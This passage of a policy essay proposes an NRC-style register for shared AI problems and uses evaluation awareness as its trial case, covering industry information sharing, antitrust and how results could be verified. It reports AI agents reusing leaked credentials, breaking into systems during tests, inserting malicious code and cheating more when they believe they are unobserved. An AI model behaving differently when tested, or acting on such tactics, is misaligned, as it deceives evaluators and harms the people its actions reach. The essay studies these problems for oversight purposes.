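The runs also affected each other. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

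AISI needs developers' cooperation to do such work, and it can't make them wait for its results. It found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word for it. The same gap between decision and verification kept the strainer issue open for so long, but in the GPT-5.5 case no one had the authority to insist on verification.

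The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency. It has also compared developers. In 2025, for example, it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American ones. In early 2026 it asked for comments on the security of AI agents in general, which is closer to how the NRC approached generic issues. But neither a comparison nor a request for comments obliges developers to change their models.

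### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats from people trying to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them;
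- dangerous abilities, including those related to biological weapons, hacking and acting without human control.

Members can use what they receive only for safety and security. In its *Progress Update* (2026), the Forum reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many flaws members had shared or corrected. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that it was unclear in detail how companies used the agreement.

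The agreement is better suited to sharing information about a new jailbreak than about a faulty test. A misconfigured test environment is not really a model weakness, an outside threat or a dangerous capability, although members may use shared information to improve their evaluations. The agreement also leaves out developers such as xAI and Alibaba, though the Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies.

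In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum argues that voluntary sharing should stay separate from compulsory reporting, because companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem also obliges them to tell a regulator. It would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing. This is a fair concern, but the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was also a near miss. If only the companies hear about such events, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has acted on them.

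Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, but only with models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that fear of antitrust law may discourage companies from including unreleased models. Joint tests limited to released models can find a shared flaw only after the public has begun using them.

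### Reports and incident databases

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on AI risks for governments. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The report can identify a weakness that appears in many models, but nobody has to respond. Bengio also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, which could in principle issue a formal alert about such a weakness.

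Incident databases record what went wrong, but they do not necessarily show what events have in common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles. It has two entries for the break-ins by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Someone counting entries could mistake them for separate events. The first entry mentions that a similar incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic's review, but that does not show whether the causes were the same.

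In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed something closer to a system for common flaws. They wanted outside researchers to have a standard form for reporting flaws and legal protection for testing in good faith. They also wanted a way to send each report to every developer it might affect. Such a delivery system would have been useful in July, when Irregular had to contact its customers separately, but it would not settle who decides whether a flaw is serious or who checks the repairs.

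### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. Telling a rival about a broken test is unlikely to do that. Agreeing with a rival not to release a model until both have fixed a problem is riskier, because it could reduce what customers get for their money.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026) sets out their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that people who pay for AI services are harmed when companies agree to move more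 slowly than competition would allow. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

Public statements of support don't obviously amount to an agreement, and the subscribers would have to show that they do. The case could still make companies more cautious. Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that it would help if the government mediated such discussions "or at least" enabled them.

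Supporters of legal protection point out that companies may abandon useful work for fear of a lawsuit. A Lawfare article on joint safety work suggested that Congress could create a "safe harbour", a category of cooperation protected from antitrust claims, or copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the federal antitrust agencies for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that also favours free markets, wanted clearer guidance on standards and safety testing.

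The case against an exemption is that companies could use safety as an excuse to limit competition. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements between powerful companies would make AI more dangerous because the companies' own interests would shape the safety rules. According to Huamani, the subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety but oppose any agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

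Clearer guidance from regulators would probably be enough to let developers exchange test results or warn each other about a faulty environment, since the Forum's members already share some information under existing law. A joint promise to delay models is harder to protect without also protecting an ordinary cartel. A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring every developer to make the same repair, because each company would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its rivals. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or a government agency for such rules.

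## Models that recognise tests: one shared AI problem tracked as a generic issue

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Researchers have found test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, in models from both American and Chinese companies, so it is a good trial case for handling a shared AI problem the way the NRC handled generic issues.

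### The evidence for test recognition

It helps to distinguish whether a model can spot a test when asked, whether it thinks about being tested without being asked, and whether that thought changes what it does.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognise tests. They gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and had nine models classify each one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overall score as 0.83, and the best score for transcripts of agents at work as 0.95. The scale is the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Given one transcript of each kind, a model that scores 0.83 will rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time.

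Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, built a newer benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need. If four of a model's five answers pointed to a test, the transcript scored 0.8. The 12 models compared had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, and four open models scored 0.78 to 0.81. All three companies have since released more capable models.

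Models also consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29 percent of transcripts. AISI published results from its pre-release testing in December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

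These percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. A model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a cautious model might do so in ordinary conversations too. The 96 percent figure would be much more informative alongside the same figure for real use.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the research lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

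The effect on behaviour is harder to establish. To look for it, Anthropic's investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how clearly recognising a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold on this score, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

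In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the opposite direction if it was false. The gap between test and real behaviour was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might continue despite a warning it should have heeded.

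Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same mention barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, with a wording chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, an evaluator who had used only the prompt that mentioned the benchmark would have seen about a fifth of the cheating.

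### Why a review of one model cannot settle it

If evaluators run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves, they can be 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar situations. But if in 960 of those runs the model considered whether it was being tested, only the other 40 show how it behaves when the thought does not arise. Those 40 clean runs rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7 percent. The evaluators would need about 25,000 runs to get back to 0.3 percent. Even then, the model might have recognised some of the tests without mentioning it.

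The doubt is therefore about the method of measurement, as it was with emergency cooling, when the same disputed calculations supported every plant.

AISI and Anthropic ran into this problem when they investigated AISI's July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Both published their findings on 23 October, Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but did not agree on why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have had better training or might have been better at recognising the test, and running the same test on them again cannot show which.

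AISI's part of the investigation also makes it harder to excuse a model on the grounds that it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the original test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave bad arguments for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

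A model can also be misinformed about whether a test is sealed off, as Claude was in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. If it behaves worse when it believes nothing is real, it can do damage outside the test.

Even the measurements of test recognition have faults that a single developer might miss. Li and colleagues found that every judge model, whichever company made it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. A set of questions that worked well for one model could also lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the difference between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in their comparison.

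However, only the developers have a full record of real use. Li and colleagues had to rely on public transcripts, which they acknowledge are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. A good solution needs both the developers' data and a method that no single developer owns.

### A proposal based on the NRC's six stages

The arrangement in the table is a proposal that adapts the NRC's six stages to AI and uses existing bodies where possible. A government institute such as AISI would keep the register, because it already tests several developers' models. A panel of outside experts, like the EU's Scientific Panel, would publish its own opinion before the institute closed an issue.

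| Stage | Who acts | What they do | The stage ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Anyone can propose an issue; the institute accepts or rejects it | Show the weakness in several developers' models or in a shared test | The institute publishes a description, a named manager and a date for the next decision |
| Ranking | The institute, after hearing the panel | Estimate how many decisions depend on the doubtful tests, and how wrong those tests could be | The institute publishes the rank and its reasons |
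| Resolution | Institutes, outside researchers and developers | Try out methods on models from several developers | The institute adopts a method, or explains why none is needed, and the panel agrees |
| Imposition | The European Commission's AI Office in the EU; developers by public commitment elsewhere | Require or promise use of the method | Every affected developer has a published schedule |
| Implementation | Each developer | Retest models in service and apply the method to new ones | Each developer certifies in writing that it has finished |
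| Verification | The institute or an independent evaluator such as METR | Repeat some of the tests and compare them with records of real use | The results agree within a margin set in advance |

Test recognition would easily pass the first stage. AISI has already done much of what identification requires. In May 2026, it interviewed 25 experts about how oversight might weaken for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December it followed up with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

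An entry about whether models can recognise tests would be too narrow, as the committee's 1972 item on pump inlet pressure was. The institute would do better to write that safety test results may not reflect how a model behaves in use because the model recognises the tests. Models that mistake real situations for tests should have a separate entry, because that problem needs a different remedy.

The NRC's ranking formula, dollars per unit of radiation dose avoided, has no counterpart for test recognition, because nobody can say how often test recognition will lead to an accident or how bad the accident would be. But the NRC also ranked an issue HIGH if its risk was unusually uncertain and a pessimistic estimate suggested an important safety concern. Test recognition fits that description. In the example of 1,000 clean runs, the highest rate consistent with the evidence rose from 0.3 percent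 to about 7 percent.

The issue should rank HIGH even though OpenAI's six models did worse in tests, which means the tests may exaggerate the danger. The direction of the error seems to differ between models, so evaluators do not know which way to correct their results.

### What would count as resolved

It would be a mistake to keep the issue open until models stop recognising tests. More capable models tend to be better at it, and recognising a test is harmless if the model then behaves normally. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to point out a suspected test but ask it to act as though the consequences may be real. What matters is the size of this difference:

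gap = rate of safe behaviour in comparable real use − rate of safe behaviour in tests

Hsu and Arnesen measured a gap of this kind, and OpenAI has begun to track it. The issue would count as resolved once a published method had correctly estimated the gap for models from at least three developers, including a model the method's designers had never seen, and the panel had publicly agreed. The institute could instead close the issue by documenting that the gap was too small to matter. An agreement to study the problem or an untried guideline would not be enough, because too many items on the committee's 1970s list were called "resolved" on that basis.

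The number of cases evaluators need depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. If a model misbehaves about 5 percent of the time, they can measure the gap between its rates of misbehaviour in tests and in real use to within 2 percentage points by examining about 900 cases of each. If it misbehaves once in 10,000 cases, measuring the gap to within one in 10,000 takes about 77,000 of each. Developers have that many records of real use, but somebody would have to recognise the misbehaviour in them, and nobody should wait for the most dangerous kinds to occur.

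For rare behaviour, researchers can instead hold an auditing game, in which one team prepares models with known hidden faults and another team tries to find them. AISI published the results of one such game in December 2025, comparing ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Researchers can also alter the activity inside a model that is associated with recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed the model's behaviour on safety tests. This is good evidence of cause and effect, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have. Neither approach shows what a model will do in every real situation, so a sensible method would probably combine both with the gap.

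### Making the change and checking it

Requiring a new test would be cheaper than most reactor backfits, because a developer can retest a model while people keep using it. Developers replace their models within months, so the NRC's usual three-year deadline would be far too long. A reasonable deadline would be three months or the next major release, whichever came first. If the retest showed a large gap, the developer would have to retrain the model or restrict what it could do, which could be expensive.

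Developers already publish some of the information, but not in comparable forms. Anthropic reports how often recognition shaped a choice, while OpenAI measures the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Li and colleagues want developers to report a recognition score beside every safety result. That would be a useful minimum, and the register could add the gap and its margin of error.

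Anthropic's search for break-ins showed that verification needs an outsider. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set with internet access that its July review had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the company searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found nothing else as serious.

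This search was far more thorough than any law required, yet the missing transcripts were found only because someone else was going to look at them. The search also relied on one Claude model to check others, and these models may share the same blind spots. An institute could reduce that risk by having people and a different developer's model check a random sample.

The register should list separate dates for the decision, the change and the check, because these were years apart in the strainer case. The issue should also reopen automatically if a new model's gap falls outside the accepted margin, or if a serious incident involves behaviour that the tests missed.

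### Releasing models while the issue is open

A developer cannot rely on most of the grounds that the Yellow Creek board accepted for licensing reactors with an issue open. Nobody can promise a solution before the next release, and the problem is not too unlikely to matter. The case for releasing a model therefore has to be that the harm would be limited even if the tests were wrong. Under this proposal, a developer would have to meet four conditions:

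- It does not count good behaviour in runs where the model considered that it was being tested. The 1971 cooling criteria did something similar when they treated emergency water injected during blowdown as lost. Bad behaviour counts in full, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, even if the model thought it was in a simulation.
- It assumes that the model could have somewhat greater dangerous abilities than it showed, in case it held back.
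- It releases the model in steps, with few users and permissions at first, and watches what happens.
- Its permission to continue lapses after six months, or when the next model replaces this one, unless it provides new evidence.

The third and fourth conditions follow the Institute for Security and Technology, which still considers pre-release tests necessary but would give them less weight than staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

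In the example of 1,000 runs, the first condition would leave the developer with only 40 it could use as evidence of good behaviour. That is a strong incentive to design better tests, but it could also encourage developers to measure recognition badly. The institute would therefore have to specify how recognition is measured, and the measurement could not rely only on what the model writes.

Monitoring is also a weaker safeguard than it was a year ago, if AISI is right that agents are becoming harder to monitor. The conditions would have to cover a developer's internal use as well as public release, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. These conditions could justify releasing a model of modest ability. But if a model could help with a major attack, and the only evidence of its restraint came from tests it had recognised, the conditions would not justify releasing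 it.

### Where the reactor analogy is weakest

A pressure vessel behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. The semiscale tests misled people because the rig was too small, and a bigger test could correct that. But a more capable AI model may recognise a test that earlier models mistook for real use, so a method that worked last year can stop working. The issue may never be resolved permanently, and each resolution would need an expiry date.

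The NRC could also refuse a licence, but no US agency issues a general licence for AI models. No US hearing would consider a panel's public disagreement in the way that hearings considered the reactor committee's letters. It might still influence customers, and government buyers could write the register's methods into their contracts. In the EU, the AI Office could act on the disagreement, but a developer outside the EU's reach could ignore the whole process.

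No one can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a test later proves misleading, the developer can correct the next version, but copies of the old one will stay in use. The staged release and the six-month limit would not work for an open model either. An open release therefore needs stronger evidence at the start, which is awkward because the reliability of that evidence is in doubt.

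The NRC and the industry disagreed about failures to shut down, but both counted them per demand and per reactor-year. AI researchers have not agreed on a unit, which could be a conversation, a task or a day of an agent's work. Rates also vary widely between situations. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time across the benchmark that peralice helped build, but 34 percent of the time on one task. Researchers could use the register to rank issues by urgency, but not yet to estimate how much risk each one adds.

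Reactors run for decades, while AI models can change faster than people can write about them. Four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice published a finding that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. A resolution that took the NRC's usual "several months to a few years" could therefore be out of date by the time it was finished. But because models are replaced so quickly, a new requirement can reach nearly all of a company's users with its next model, whereas many reactors went decades without the improvements required of newer ones.

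Finding independent experts is also a problem. The reactor committee could find its members outside the industry, but much of the best evidence on test recognition comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, or from testers who need their cooperation. The panel could exclude anyone who works for a developer or has a financial stake in one, and question the developers' staff as witnesses. But its members would still need access to the models and to records of real use, and without a legal right to that access they would depend on the companies they were judging.

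### Halting releases, better reviews or a more resilient society

People who would halt model releases until issues like this are resolved can point to the rule on reactors failing to shut down, which took fifteen years. Regulators kept licensing plants during that time, so the industry lost little by continuing to argue. A halt would give developers a strong reason to pay for the research and share their data. Waiting to solve the problem may also make it harder, since each generation of models has tended to be better at recognising tests.

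Slowing down has some support inside the AI companies. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026) relays an Axios report that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed keeping unreleased models inside the company, or even pausing their training.

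If only releases were halted, the models would still exist, and the worst break-ins of 2026 happened before release. A complete halt could delay the research needed to lift it, because researchers need some real use to compare with the tests. A halt makes most sense for models with dangerous abilities and for open weights, where a mistake is permanent.

Others, such as cheema in criticising Anthropic, would rather improve each developer's own reviews. The company has the tools to look inside Mythos 5.2 and the records to compare tests with real use, so it could estimate the effect now without waiting for an international process. The evidence also suggests that the effect differs a great deal between models, even between two versions of Fable. If so, a single correction for all models would be wrong for most of them.

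This is a good argument for measuring each model separately, which the proposal would leave to the developers, but it is less convincing against a shared method. OpenAI and Anthropic have each studied test recognition seriously, but their published results cannot be compared. A company that designs its own measure, applies it to its own model and reports the result is also asking for a lot of trust.

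Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want more effort put into societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, with model alignment as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and think it must become central. They also criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, though they accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience.

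Their approach is most useful for problems that the register handles poorly. Secure software limits the damage from a hacking agent whether or not the agent recognised its tests, and it also works against open models that nobody can recall. But the approach does not help a hospital decide whether to give a particular agent access to its records, because the hospital needs to know how that agent will behave. Resilience also takes time to build, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does.
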